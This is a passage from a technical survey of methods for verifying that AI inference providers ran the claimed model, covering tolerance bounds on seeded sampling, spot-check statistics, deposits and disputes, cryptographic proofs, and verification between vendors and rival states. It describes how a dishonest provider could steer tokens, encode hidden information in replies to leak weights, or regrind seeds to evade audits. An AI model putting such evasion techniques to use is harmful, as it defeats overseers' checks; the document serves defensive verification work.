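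P(token is admissible) = p·e^(t/T) / (1 + p(e^(t/T) − 1)) ≤ e^(t/T) · p

In the earlier example, the three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. With t = 0.1 and T = 1, they are admissible 62.4%, 32.1% and 10.9% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100% because the noise sometimes leaves two or more tokens admissible.

To extend this to a whole text, fix one text y of n tokens, including the end marker. The verifier's logits at each position depend only on the prompt and the earlier tokens of y, and the noise at different positions is independent. The chance that all n tokens are admissible is therefore the product of their separate chances. The provider can send y only when all of them are admissible, so

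P(provider sends y) ≤ e^(nt/T) · p(y)

This makes no assumption about how the provider chooses. It may compute all the noise in advance and search through every acceptable text. Since no text becomes more than e^(nt/T) times as likely, the average logarithm of this ratio can't exceed nt/T either:

KL(q ‖ p) ≤ nt/T nats

A provider who can also choose among m seeds can multiply the ratio by at most m, which adds ln m to the limit.

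The provider can't make a text arbitrarily rare either. The verifier will accept only y if every token of y wins by more than t, which happens with probability at least e^(−nt/T) · p(y). But this lower bound doesn't hold if the provider can refuse to answer.

### The slack depends on the model's uncertainty

With t = 0.1 and T = 1, the limit for 500 tokens is 50 nats, a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. That would be nearly useless, but the exact formula gives a much lower limit wherever the model is confident. A token of probability p adds at most

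t/T − ln(1 + p(e^(t/T) − 1))

which is roughly (t/T)(1 − p) when t/T is small.

| Probability of each token | Limit per token, nats | Limit for 500 such tokens, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.010 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.049 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 45 |
| 0.001 | 0.100 | 50 |

For a text with 450 tokens of probability 0.99 and 50 of probability 0.5, the limit is 2.9 nats. The provider can therefore make the text at most 18 times as likely, no more than it could by trying 18 seeds. The verifier already has the probabilities, so it can compute this limit for each text it checks.

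Even when the limit is low, the provider can often have a choice of token somewhere in a reply. Where two tokens are equally likely, both are admissible 5% of the time. Over 50 such positions, there is a 92% chance that both are admissible at least once. The provider could therefore make a small change to most replies of this kind, although it could seldom force a particular one.

Much of the 50-nat limit comes from letting the provider look ahead. If it had to commit to each token before learning the noise for the next, each token's probability given the preceding text would stay within a factor of e^(t/T) in both directions. The KL divergence per token would then be at most (t/T) · tanh(t/2T), which is 0.005 nats in this example, or 2.5 nats for 500 tokens. Rinberg and colleagues suggest such an arrangement, in which a trusted system holds the key and the server must request each token's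 randomness from it. Fanucci and El Hassani decided against revealing noise step by step because their machines need to generate text without waiting for a coordinator. Preventing look-ahead would not change the limit for any single text, since a provider aiming at one text gains nothing by looking ahead.

Even without deliberate steering, a large tolerance can change how well a model performs. *Hibana* (2026) speeds up speculative decoding by accepting some draft tokens more often than exact sampling would. Its rule makes no token more than e^s times as likely as it would be under exact sampling, which is the same form of limit as here. On one of its tests, accuracy fell from 85.7% with s = 0.1 to 76.3% with s = 1.

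### What the limit requires

The seed must be random and outside the provider's control. If many requests share a seed, the limit still holds for each reply, but the limits for different replies can't be multiplied together because their noise isn't independent.

The verifier must also check every token, because changing a single word may be enough to reverse the meaning of an answer. If a token is unchecked, a dishonest provider can force a choice that had probability p, making it 1/p times as likely, and then sample every later token exactly as the seed requires.

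The probabilities in the formula come from the verifier's logits, so the limit is on the output's distance from the base distribution as the verifier computes it. If the verifier loads the wrong weights, the limit applies to the wrong model's distribution.

Top-k and top-p filters need separate treatment because a token that the verifier's filter removes has a base probability of zero, so accepting it even once makes the KL divergence infinite. Rejecting all such tokens keeps the limit valid but also rejects honest tokens near the filter's edge. Song instead checks whether each token could have passed the provider's filter given the permitted rounding. In a test with 4,096 tokens, top-p at 0.95 and logit errors of up to 0.1, this rule admitted an average of 2.6 tokens per step, compared with 676 for a simpler rule with one loosened cutoff for the whole vocabulary.

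Lower temperatures weaken the guarantee, because the limit depends on t/T. At T = 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 allows up to 100 nats over 500 tokens. Under greedy decoding, the base distribution puts all its probability on one text, so the KL divergence is infinite if the provider ever sends a different one.

### Why an average score is not enough

A limit on the average score doesn't give this guarantee, because the provider can use the whole allowance on the few tokens that matter most. An average of 0.1 over 500 tokens allows a total of 50. A one-in-a-million token typically falls short of the winner by about 14, so the provider could insert three of them anywhere and follow the seed for the rest. With a limit of 0.1 on every token, each of the three would pass only about 1.1 times in a million.

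Clipping makes this worse. Suppose the verifier clips scores at 0.12, as Karvonen and colleagues did for one model, and accepts an average of up to 0.001 over 10,000 tokens. The scores can then add up to 10, so the provider could freely choose up to 83 tokens, enough for a short paragraph. The verifier needs a limit on each token to prevent steering.

### Tolerance under the inverse transform

The inverse probability transform gives a much weaker guarantee, because a tolerance on its random number u adds a fixed amount to every token's chance instead of multiplying it. If the verifier accepts a token whenever u is within 0.005 of its interval, the interval effectively grows by 0.005 on each side. A token of probability 0.001 then becomes admissible with probability 0.011, eleven times as often. A one-in-a-million token becomes admissible about 10,000 times as often. (Tokens at either end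 of the range gain on only one side.)

The additions accumulate over a long text. Suppose each of 500 positions has a one-in-a-million token the provider would like to use. An honest sampler would produce at least one of these tokens in about 0.05% of replies. With this tolerance on u, the provider could use at least one in 99.3% of replies. Under Gumbel-max with t = 0.1 and T = 1, it could do so in only about 0.055% of replies.

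The inverse transform also produces more honest mismatches, so it needs a wider tolerance. Each token's interval starts at the sum of the probabilities of all earlier tokens in the vocabulary, so small errors in thousands of unlikely tokens can add up and move the boundaries of likely ones. Under Gumbel-max, an error in one logit affects only that token's sum. Fanucci and El Hassani measured the difference at positions where no token had a probability of 99% or more.

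| Machine that wrote the text | Mismatches, inverse transform | Mismatches, Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, final layer in bf16 | 3.73% | 1.55% |
| Honest, final layer in fp32 | 2.18% | 0.85% |
| 8-bit weights | 8.06% | 3.88% |

With the inverse transform, an earlier version of the check rejected 55 of 64 honest groups of replies on instruction-following tasks, where match rates were about nine percentage points lower than in mathematics and programming. Gumbel-max shrank that gap to about 0.2 points. It also made 8-bit weights easier to detect from a single reply, raising the AUC from 0.82–0.86 to at least 0.98.

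Song rejects a pure inverse transform for the same reason but uses it for part of each draw, because his cryptographic proofs would otherwise have to cover a separate random number for every token. His sampler divides the vocabulary into groups of 32 tokens, chooses a group by Gumbel-max, and then chooses a token within it by the inverse transform. If the token has probability p, its group has probability b and the tolerance has width w, the provider can reach the token with a probability of at most about

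(1 + 2w)p + wb

The group's probability now limits the additive term. Song estimates w at 0.08 to 0.24 when the engine computes logits in bf16 at T = 1, and at about 0.0025 in fp32. For a token of probability 0.001 in a group of probability 0.05, bf16 makes the token 5 to 13 times as likely, while fp32 makes it 13% more likely. Song therefore requires fp32 logits.

### Counting admissible tokens

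Rinberg and colleagues measure the remaining freedom differently. They count the admissible tokens at each position and add up the logarithms:

Σᵢ log₂ |Aᵢ|

Here Aᵢ is the set of tokens the verifier would accept at position i. A position with one acceptable token adds 0 bits, one with two adds 1 bit, and one with eight adds 3 bits. The sum is an upper bound on the information the provider's choices could carry, however the provider makes them. Unlike the KL divergence, the sum doesn't depend on how likely the tokens are, so it also works for greedy decoding.

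The two measures are related because, for a random seed, the average number of acceptable texts is the sum, over all texts, of the chance that each is acceptable. By the earlier inequality, this sum is at most e^(nt/T). In the example of 500 tokens with t = 0.1 and T = 1, the choice among acceptable texts can therefore carry at most 50 nats, or 72 bits, on average. Rinberg and colleagues' sum covers only one text, and a provider could steer towards texts with more near-ties.

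A verifier needs to accept only a few alternatives to allow for honest variation. The team sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the replies in a tree that branched wherever they differed. About 95% of the points in the tree had one continuation, 5% had two, and 0.2% had more. When the team ran Llama-3.1-8B on its own server, 99.8% of the points had only one continuation.

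In the main experiment, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B answered 500 chat prompts in up to 500 tokens each, at temperature 1 with top-k 50 and top-p 0.95. The verifier estimated how likely each token was to be sampled, given the seed and some random error in the logits, and treated tokens whose probability exceeded a threshold as safe.

The threshold alone worked poorly for Qwen3-30B-A3B. About 0.1% of its honest tokens received the lowest possible score, as did many implausible tokens, so accepting them would have meant accepting much of the vocabulary. The team therefore also used each token's rank by logit. A low-scoring token counted as suspicious if it ranked among the top eight, and as dangerous otherwise. Each suspicious token added 3 bits to the total, and each dangerous one added the full size of the vocabulary, about 16 bits.

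For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the information the output could carry to less than 0.5% of the maximum. With the paper's baseline of 16 bits per token, that limit is about 0.08 bits per token, or 40 bits for a 500-token reply. The team concludes that, at a terabyte of traffic a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, for this result, but the introduction gives 10⁻²%, or 0.01%. For 500-token replies, the first rate would produce about five false alarms per reply, and the second about one in every 20 replies. The paper's charts show the rate in percent, so the abstract may be missing a percent sign.

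The 0.5% figure was measured on ordinary chat prompts and could be higher if an attacker chose prompts that produce many near-ties. Rinberg and colleagues leave this question open. Their most general theorem doesn't settle it, because it guarantees a false-alarm rate below 100% only at thresholds so loose that the limit on the number of acceptable texts exceeds the number of possible texts.

Another of their theorems gives a tighter limit if the outside receiver doesn't know the seed, the noise depends on the preceding tokens, and the server has little time to search for convenient texts. If 2% of positions have two admissible tokens, the limit is about 0.02 bits per token. The paper presents its formula for a still stricter arrangement as the stronger result, but with the same values it gives a looser limit of 0.86 bits, so the formula probably contains an error.

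### Slack against false alarms

A tighter tolerance limits how far the provider can deviate from an honest sample, but it also rejects more honest tokens. The next table uses the scores that Karvonen and colleagues recorded for honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B on an H200. The last two columns are calculated here and assume T = 1 and independent rejections.

| Tolerance | Honest tokens rejected | Honest 500-token replies rejected | How often a token of probability 10% is admissible |
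|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.1% | 39% | 11% |
| 1.93 | 0.01% | 5% | 43% |
| 4.28 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 89% |

To reject only 0.5% of honest replies, a verifier would have to let the provider use a token with 10% probability almost whenever it liked. The verifier's filters removed another 0.04% of honest tokens, which alone would cause about 18% of replies to be rejected. The true rejection rates are probably somewhat lower, because benign mismatches tend to cluster in the same replies.

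As with activation fingerprints, matching the provider's hardware helps most. When the provider ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on an A100, a verifier using an H200 needed a tolerance of 4.02 to accept 99.9% of the honest tokens that passed the filters, compared with only 0.01 when both parties had the same set-up. Over 500 tokens at T = 1, a tolerance of 0.01 allows at most 5 nats.

A tight tolerance is also easier to accept when a false alarm does little harm. Rinberg and colleagues suggest holding back a reply that fails the check and generating it again. Doing this with the same seed on a trusted machine takes only some of an honest provider's computing time and doesn't give a dishonest provider another draw. Reliquary, the training network run by Fanucci and El Hassani, replaces mismatched tokens anyway, so it can accept scores of up to 8, which could make a rare token almost 3,000 times as likely.

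Rinberg and colleagues also propose that the server look for near-ties and settle them by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. This would remove the provider's choice when both parties agree on which tokens are tied. But rounding can affect whether a token counts as tied, so some disagreements would remain over tokens near the cutoff.

If the records are complete, exact replay removes the trade-off because honest replies always match. With t = 0, the formula gives a factor of 1, so the accepted texts follow the base distribution exactly, apart from any choice among seeds or refusal to answer. The base distribution then includes the effects of rounding on the recorded hardware at the recorded batch sizes.

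## Spot checks, disputes and the cost of full cryptographic proofs

A verifier can rarely afford to replay every output, so it usually makes spot checks on a random sample of the log. Suppose that a share f of the outputs is false and that a check exposes a false output with probability d. Each check then finds a problem with probability fd, and k independent checks find at least one with probability

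1 − (1 − fd)ᵏ

If 1% of outputs are false and a check always exposes a false output, 300 checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one, and 459 checks have a 99% chance. More generally, if a fraction f of outputs are false and a check exposes a false output with probability d, the verifier needs about 3/(fd) checks for a 95% chance and 4.6/(fd) for a 99% chance when fd is small, however long the log is. If a check exposes only one false output in five, the verifier needs five times as many checks.

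A clean sample bounds the share of false outputs in the log, but it doesn't show that any particular unchecked output is genuine. The table assumes perfect checks and a log of a million outputs.

| False outputs in the log | Chance that 300 checks find one | Chance that 3,000 checks find one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

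Spot checks are good at catching a provider who secretly uses a compressed model for much of its traffic, but poor at catching one who alters a single important reply. To find one false output with 95% probability, the verifier would have to check 95% of the log. The verifier may do better to check every output in a small high-stakes category and sample the rest.

False alarms also limit what a sample can show. If a check wrongly fails 1% of honest outputs, it will raise alarms on an honest log as often as a perfect check would on a log with 1% false outputs. The verifier then has to compare the alarm rate with the rate expected from an honest log, or confirm each alarm by an exact replay.

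### When a penalty deters

A provider who expects to lose more from audits than it gains has no financial reason to cheat. Let g be the gain from one false output, a the share of outputs that the verifier audits, and F the penalty for a failed audit. The expected profit from one false output is g − adF, so cheating loses money on average if

adF > g

Suppose a cheaper model saves the provider one cent per reply, the verifier audits 1% of replies, and the probability d that an audit detects a false reply is 0.9. The penalty must then exceed $1.11 per false reply to make cheating unprofitable. If an advertiser offers $10,000 for one altered reply, the penalty must exceed $1.1 million.

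The formula assumes a separate penalty for each false output. With a single penalty of $2, a provider who falsifies 1,000 replies gains $10 and loses at most $2. The verifier can fix this by replaying the rest of the log after one failed audit and charging for every false output it finds.

False alarms weaken deterrence because honest providers sometimes pay the penalty too. If an audit wrongly fails an honest output with probability e, the condition becomes a(d − e)F > g. Yao and colleagues derive a similar condition for their system TAO. They also conclude that deliberately steering an output would cost a provider more than the fee for the task, but they don't count what an outsider might pay for the altered answer.

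A penalty works only if someone can collect it, so these systems usually require providers to post a deposit in advance. The penalty won't deter an intruder who has no deposit to lose, or a state that values the result more than the money.

### Committing before the sample is drawn

The provider must fix its record before it learns which parts the verifier will check. *VeriLLM* does this with Merkle trees. A participant hashes each of its values, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the participant to all the values. To reveal one of a million values later, the participant sends that value and 20 hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root.

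Once every participant has published a root, a hash of all the roots provides a public seed that selects the positions to open. If a share α of a participant's values is wrong, opening (1/α) ln(1/δ) positions keeps the participant's chance of escaping detection below δ. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 300 positions.

If a seed depends only on the participants' own commitments, a party can still use the loophole described earlier and try variants until it likes the result. *Seal, Then Sample* tested this by dividing a run of the small model GPT-2 into parts and falsifying a result that two neighbouring parts share. A random sample of ten from the 25 eligible parts should include at least one of those two 65% of the time. But an attacker who could recommit and redraw needed an average of three attempts, at 12.5 milliseconds each, to get a sample that missed both.

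The seed should therefore include a value from an outside source, such as a public randomness beacon. Only one commitment per request should count, because an attacker could otherwise register many before the beacon value appears and use one that passes the spot check. In *VeriLLM*'s detailed protocol, a scheduler uses a secret key and a verifiable random function to compute the positions from the commitments. A worker can't search for a favourable draw on its own, but a dishonest scheduler could help it.

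*VeriLLM* reports a verification overhead of about 1% of inference, but its timings suggest 2.6% for the replay, which took 33 milliseconds for a reply that took 1,278 milliseconds to generate. The protocol compares the final token with the most probable one, so it would need a seeded version of that check to cover random sampling.

Having the provider commit before the verifier chooses what to check can also protect checks within a single reply. In the method of Baser and colleagues, the provider commits to the activations of every layer, and the verifier then picks layers and recomputes some of their activation values from the committed inputs and the public weights. The verifier doesn't need a GPU. For a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the provider's extra work took 98.6 milliseconds, about 1% of the inference time, and the check took 12 milliseconds.

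If the verifier picks a faulty layer with probability p, a share ρ of that layer's entries is wrong, and it checks k of them, it detects the fault with probability

p[1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ]

More entries cannot raise this above p. Baser and colleagues prefer layers where disturbances change the output most, but a provider who knows that rule can cheat in the others, so they also describe a version that sometimes picks layers at random.

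*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports similarly low overhead for opening the activations along a path through a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Committing to the whole computation took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.4, with about 3.4 megabytes of data to send. Such checks are good at finding a computation that is wrong in many places, but less good at catching a provider who falsifies one intermediate value and computes everything else honestly, because there are very few errors to find.

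### Settling disputes by replay

*EigenAI* accepts outputs by default and replays them only when someone objects. Each request specifies the software, driver version, GPU type and seed. The provider signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and posts it with encrypted copies of both. During a fixed challenge period, anyone can demand a replay. A random committee then decrypts the record, runs the request again on the same type of GPU, and votes on whether the output matches byte for byte. If fewer than two thirds vote that it matches, the provider loses its deposit.

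The 10,000 matching runs mentioned earlier used 1,000 prompts. Runs on an A100 never matched those on an H100, but the test hashed the logits as well as the text, so differences of around 10⁻⁷ were enough to cause a mismatch. The team also traced some mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by turning on error correction. Under a byte-for-byte rule, such a fault could cost an honest provider its deposit. An honest provider could also lose its deposit to a dishonest group holding slightly more than a third of the votes. One honest verifier can detect fraud in this system, but punishing the fraud requires the committee.

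*EigenAI*'s committee members replay requests inside trusted execution environments, which isolate a program from the owner of the machine. The chip signs a statement identifying the program it loaded, and only approved programs receive the decryption key. A provider could also run the original inference in such an environment. The signed statement would then cover the sampler, making routine replay unnecessary. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe trusted hardware as fast but say it requires trust in the chip's maker and the protected software. *VeriLLM* and Yao and colleagues also warn of side channels, where timing or other physical traces leak secrets. The program must also derive the seed by a fair protocol, and the provider must not be able to get another draw by restarting it.

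A dispute doesn't need a vote if the parties can narrow it down to one small calculation. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply this idea to a client who gives the same job to two or more providers. If their outputs agree, the client accepts the result. If two disagree, a referee with little computing power, possibly the client, settles the matter:

1. Each provider sends hashes of its intermediate states, and the referee finds the first step where they differ.
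2. For that step, each provider sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation where the hashes differ.
3. If the providers agree on the operation's inputs but not on its result, the referee computes it and rejects the wrong answer.

The final calculation takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. One honest provider is enough for the correct output to win, but if every provider reports the same false output, no dispute starts.

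This works only if honest providers get identical results, so the team, mostly from the company Gensyn, wrote RepOps, a library that adds the terms of each sum in a fixed order and runs separate sums in parallel. It gives the same results on different GPUs but supports only fp32 and one GPU per provider. On A100s, inference took 58% longer than with standard fp32 kernels for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and 98% longer for one with 8 billion. At least two providers run every job, so the larger model needs about four times the computing time of one ordinary fp32 run.

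TAO narrows down disputes in a similar way but allows honest results to differ. Its limits for each operation are the measured deviations between GPUs, multiplied by three for safety. A challenger who replays a request and finds a larger deviation can start a dispute:

1. The provider divides the computation into N consecutive parts and publishes hashes of their inputs and outputs.
2. The challenger recomputes the parts and picks the first one whose output exceeds the limits.
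3. They divide that part in the same way, and continue until a single operation remains.

With V operations and N parts per round, this takes about log V / log N rounds. The models tested had 1,000 to 5,000 operations and took 11 to 13 rounds with two parts per round. With twelve parts per round, the language model BERT-large took about three rounds.

A theoretical bound on rounding errors settles clear cases at the last operation. For a sum of n numbers, the error is at most about (n − 1)u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in fp32. For 4,096 numbers, the bound is 0.024% of that total. A statistical version, which holds with more than 99.9% confidence, reduces this to about a sixteenth. The measured limits for language models were still 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical ones, so if the deviation is within the theoretical bound, a committee recomputes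 the operation and votes using the measured limits.

TAO's deterministic settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%, and a challenger in a dispute had to do between 0.39 and 1.24 times the arithmetic of one forward pass. None of 1,000 honest inputs led to a dispute, which by the spot-check formula is consistent with a true dispute rate of up to 0.3%. The measured limits stopped attacks that tried to change the next token by slightly changing the model's internal values. When only the statistical bound was used, up to 2.4% of these attacks succeeded on Qwen3-8B.

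These attacks attempted something harder than a real provider might need to do. The researchers divided the possible target tokens into five groups by how far their logits were from the top one, and picked a target at random from each group. Even in the closest group, their figures imply a typical gap of about 18 for Qwen3-8B. The failed attacks closed this gap by 0.77 on average. A provider that would accept any plausible alternative could use a shift of that size wherever two tokens nearly tie. At T = 1, the shift could make a token about twice as likely, according to the earlier formula for Gumbel-max sampling.

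Dispute systems also need people to keep checking when nobody cheats. A challenger paid only for exposing fraud earns nothing when providers are honest. If deterrence works, challengers therefore leave, and cheating becomes profitable again. Yao and colleagues address this with random audits funded by users' fees. *VeriLLM* pays its verifiers but makes them reveal randomly chosen values from their own replays, so they can't approve outputs without checking them.

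### Proofs that replace replay

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check a computation without repeating it. Matrix multiplication gives a simple example of how randomness makes this possible. To check a claim that Y = WX, a verifier can choose a random vector r and compare Yr with W(Xr). For n by n matrices, this takes about 3n² multiplications instead of n³, and a wrong Y is very unlikely to pass.

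In a full proof, the provider writes the whole computation as equations between integers, commits to the intermediate values, and answers random challenges about them. Most provers for large models use the sumcheck protocol, which checks a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms in n short rounds. Lookup tables handle functions such as exponentials. A zero-knowledge proof also hides private values, such as the model's weights.

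These proofs used to be far too slow for ordinary services. In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* measured 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. Later projects tried to make proofs easier to build and combine. *ZKTorch* (2025) compiles machine-learning models into proofs and accumulates them in parallel. *NanoZK* (2026) produces a separate proof of less than 4 kilobytes for each attention or feed-forward block, but it timed full blocks only at small sizes and extrapolated to GPT-2.

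The next table uses figures from Xia and colleagues and from Solberg. The figures show the scale of the improvement but are not directly comparable, because the hardware, text lengths and security levels differ.

| System | Model | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 0.39 s | One A100 |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.34–0.47 s | CPU server |
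| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.023 s | One RTX PRO 6000 |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 0.019 s | One H100 |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 16 billion parameters used per token | 0.009 s | One H100, batches of 24 |

Solberg's system, Sable, proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. This is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, partly because Sable ran on a newer GPU. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, so a verifier who has the weights and suitable hardware can replay a text in much less time than the provider needs to prove it.

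A proof is worth the extra computation when the verifier has neither. Sable's verifier checks a 135-megabyte proof in 19 seconds on one CPU core, without loading the model. Anyone can repeat the check years later without the original GPU or its software. If the provider proves a random 0.1% of its replies in full, this adds about 5% to the computation needed for inference, and the spot-check formula applies with d close to 1. The provider must still commit to all the replies before it learns which ones to prove.

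Hiding the weights takes additional work. Sable's proofs reveal some information about them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights and produces proofs of about 19 megabytes. But according to Solberg, its default proof covers only one token after a 1,024-token window, and it doesn't check sampling. Song's FlashProve-Next does check sampling.

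Proofs also require both parties to agree on the arithmetic. The equations describe an integer version of the model, which behaves slightly differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same most probable token as the bf16 model at only 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was 8.3% higher. For two Qwen3 models, scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics differed by at most 1.7 percentage points. But a provider still has to serve the integer model itself. If it served the ordinary model and tried to prove the texts afterwards, the integer model would soon produce a different token.

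A cryptographic proof removes doubts about rounding and tolerance, but it doesn't stop the provider from selecting among seeds, so a protocol still has to prevent that.

### Proving only a random part

Sampled layerwise proofs take less computation than full proofs because they cover only some of the model's run. In *Seal, Then Sample*, the provider divides the run into parts, commits to the values at every boundary, and then proves a random selection of the parts. It always proves the parts that contain the prompt and the final choice of token, so it can't attach the proof to a different answer.

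For TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, proving seven of 47 parts took 277 seconds, or 22% of the 1,256 seconds needed to prove all of them. Five of the seven were chosen at random from 45 candidates, so the proof had an 11% chance of detecting a single false part among those candidates. Fully proving a random 22% of replies would take the same proving time and catch this kind of cheating more often. Sampling parts works much better when many are false. If 20 of the 45 candidates are false, a random choice of five includes at least one false part 96% of the time.

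The largest test used Llama-2-70B, limited to eight tokens. Computing the integer version of the model took 13.5 hours on a CPU server, and proving five of its 163 parts took another 21 minutes. The verifier checked the proof in 46 seconds without the weights. But only three of the five parts were chosen at random, from 161 candidates, which gives a 1.9% chance of catching a single false part. Even if the verifier audited every reply this way, the penalty would have to be more than 54 times the gain to deter such cheating.

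Proving several requests together saves more time, because how long a proof takes depends mainly on the size of the model. A single proof covering twelve short requests to TinyLlama took 182 seconds, compared with 99 seconds for one request. However, all twelve share one random draw, so they count as one audit in the detection formula.

The prototype supports only greedy decoding and doesn't hide the weights. It also uses test parameters that would let whoever generated them forge proofs. TrueOpen, the company that developed it, plans to use the protocol in its own inference network.

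## Private weights, complete records and agreements between rivals

Replay requires the model's weights, so customers can check open-weight models themselves but must rely on the provider, or someone it gives access to the weights, to check closed ones. How much the parties must trust each other depends on whether a company is checking its own servers, a vendor is answering to customers, or rival states are inspecting each other's data centres.

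### Inside one company

The owner of a closed model can run a replay server separate from its ordinary ones. Rinberg and colleagues assume that an intruder may control both the users' requests and the outgoing replies, but that the replay server works correctly. The same server could also catch accidental faults.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had three such faults, which overlapped, in August and September 2025. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for longer texts. A misconfiguration of servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips, corrupted some replies. A compiler bug caused sampling errors in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the missing top tokens and the stray Thai and Chinese characters to one bug, but the misconfiguration caused the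 stray characters and the compiler bug caused the missing tokens.

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how the sampling fault stayed hidden. The model computed probabilities in bf16, but the compiler raised some operations to fp32. Different parts of the program could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the program sometimes dropped the most probable token. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024 and removed it in August 2025, when engineers believed they had fixed the cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate top-k routine. The routine returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

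Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline in Claude's output quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where things had gone wrong. Seeded replay would have helped with both problems, because it scores each token, so a good recovery doesn't hide a bad choice, and it can provide the score without revealing the text.

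The routing error affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in its worst hour. If replaying a misrouted reply always exposed the error, a 95% chance of catching it would have required about 375 random checks at the lower rate and 18 at the higher rate.

However, the replay server needs its own implementation of the sampler to find bugs like these. If it ran the same compiled program at the same batch size, it might drop the same token and report a match. Exact replay confirms that the provider ran the recorded software, but that software can still have bugs.

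Some faults lie outside the model. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a drop in the coding assistant's quality to three product changes. It found the inference layer unaffected, so replaying the logged prompts would have shown nothing wrong.

### Between a vendor and its customers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and many vendors sell access to them. Moonshot AI says it built a public test because the same model performed inconsistently across vendors and customers had no easy way to check (*K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, 2025). EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the test sends a vendor a fixed set of prompts and records when the model calls an external tool and what it passes to the tool. The test then compares these calls with those from Moonshot's own service. Karvonen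 and colleagues report that some vendors reached only 61% to 72% similarity.

A low score isn't enough to identify the cause. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer traced failed tool calls to outdated chat templates, which format a conversation as input for the model. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd benchmark results to wrong sampling settings. Moonshot responded by fixing the temperature at 1.0 and top-p at 0.95 for its own service's thinking mode, but still found widespread differences between vendors.

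Moonshot therefore released a broader set of six tests with its K2.6 model. One checks that a vendor enforces the required settings, and another uses long mathematics answers to reveal KV cache bugs and compression that short tests miss. Running all six took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Token-DiFR can detect 4-bit weights within 300 tokens, or about 1,000 if false alarms must be rare. It also works on a customer's ordinary requests, which matters because a vendor could recognise Moonshot's published prompts and treat them better than other requests.

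To support seeded replay, a vendor would have to accept a seed from the customer and publish its sampler code and exact software version. It would also have to return the input and output as token IDs and disclose any draft model or format rules. Karvonen and colleagues have released the necessary code for vLLM, so adoption depends mainly on whether vendors are willing to use it.

The large closed services expose much less. OpenAI accepts a seed in its Chat Completions interface and promises "mostly deterministic" outputs. Microsoft warns that replies can vary even when the seed and the reported system configuration are the same. Users moving to OpenAI's newer Responses interface found that it did not accept a seed, according to *Support for seed Parameter in the Responses API* on OpenAI's forum. In September 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-6.1 Sol through both interfaces, but its *Changelog* lists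 the November healthcare versions of GPT-6.2 under Responses only. Google's Gemini models accepted a seed through Google's software kit but not through OpenAI's library, according to a reply to Ngyn_An in *Consistent Output Gemini, optimize parametter for reproducible*.

Even a seed that always reproduced the same reply wouldn't let customers verify a closed model. They could only repeat a request and compare the replies, and a provider could pass that test by storing the first reply and sending it again. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint", but unlike an activation fingerprint, this is only a label for the current weights and configuration, so customers can't check it by recomputing it.

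An outside auditor with access to the weights could do more. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) discussed proving which version of a model is running, and the report calls this feasible with current methods and commercially useful. Customers would then know whether they were using the version that outside evaluators had tested.

### Between rival states

An agreement to restrain AI development might allow only approved models, or forbid certain uses of them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verification of such rules into four tasks:

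1. Confirm that declared models and outputs came about as claimed.
2. Confirm that declared models, data and code have the required properties.
3. Account for all the computing in known data centres.
4. Rule out secret data centres.

Replay is suited to the first task. The third requires evidence that the provider didn't write itself, which is the purpose of a gateway described by Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. It would sit on every link between the data centre and the outside world:

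1. The gateway overwrites packet header fields that could carry hidden messages and releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.
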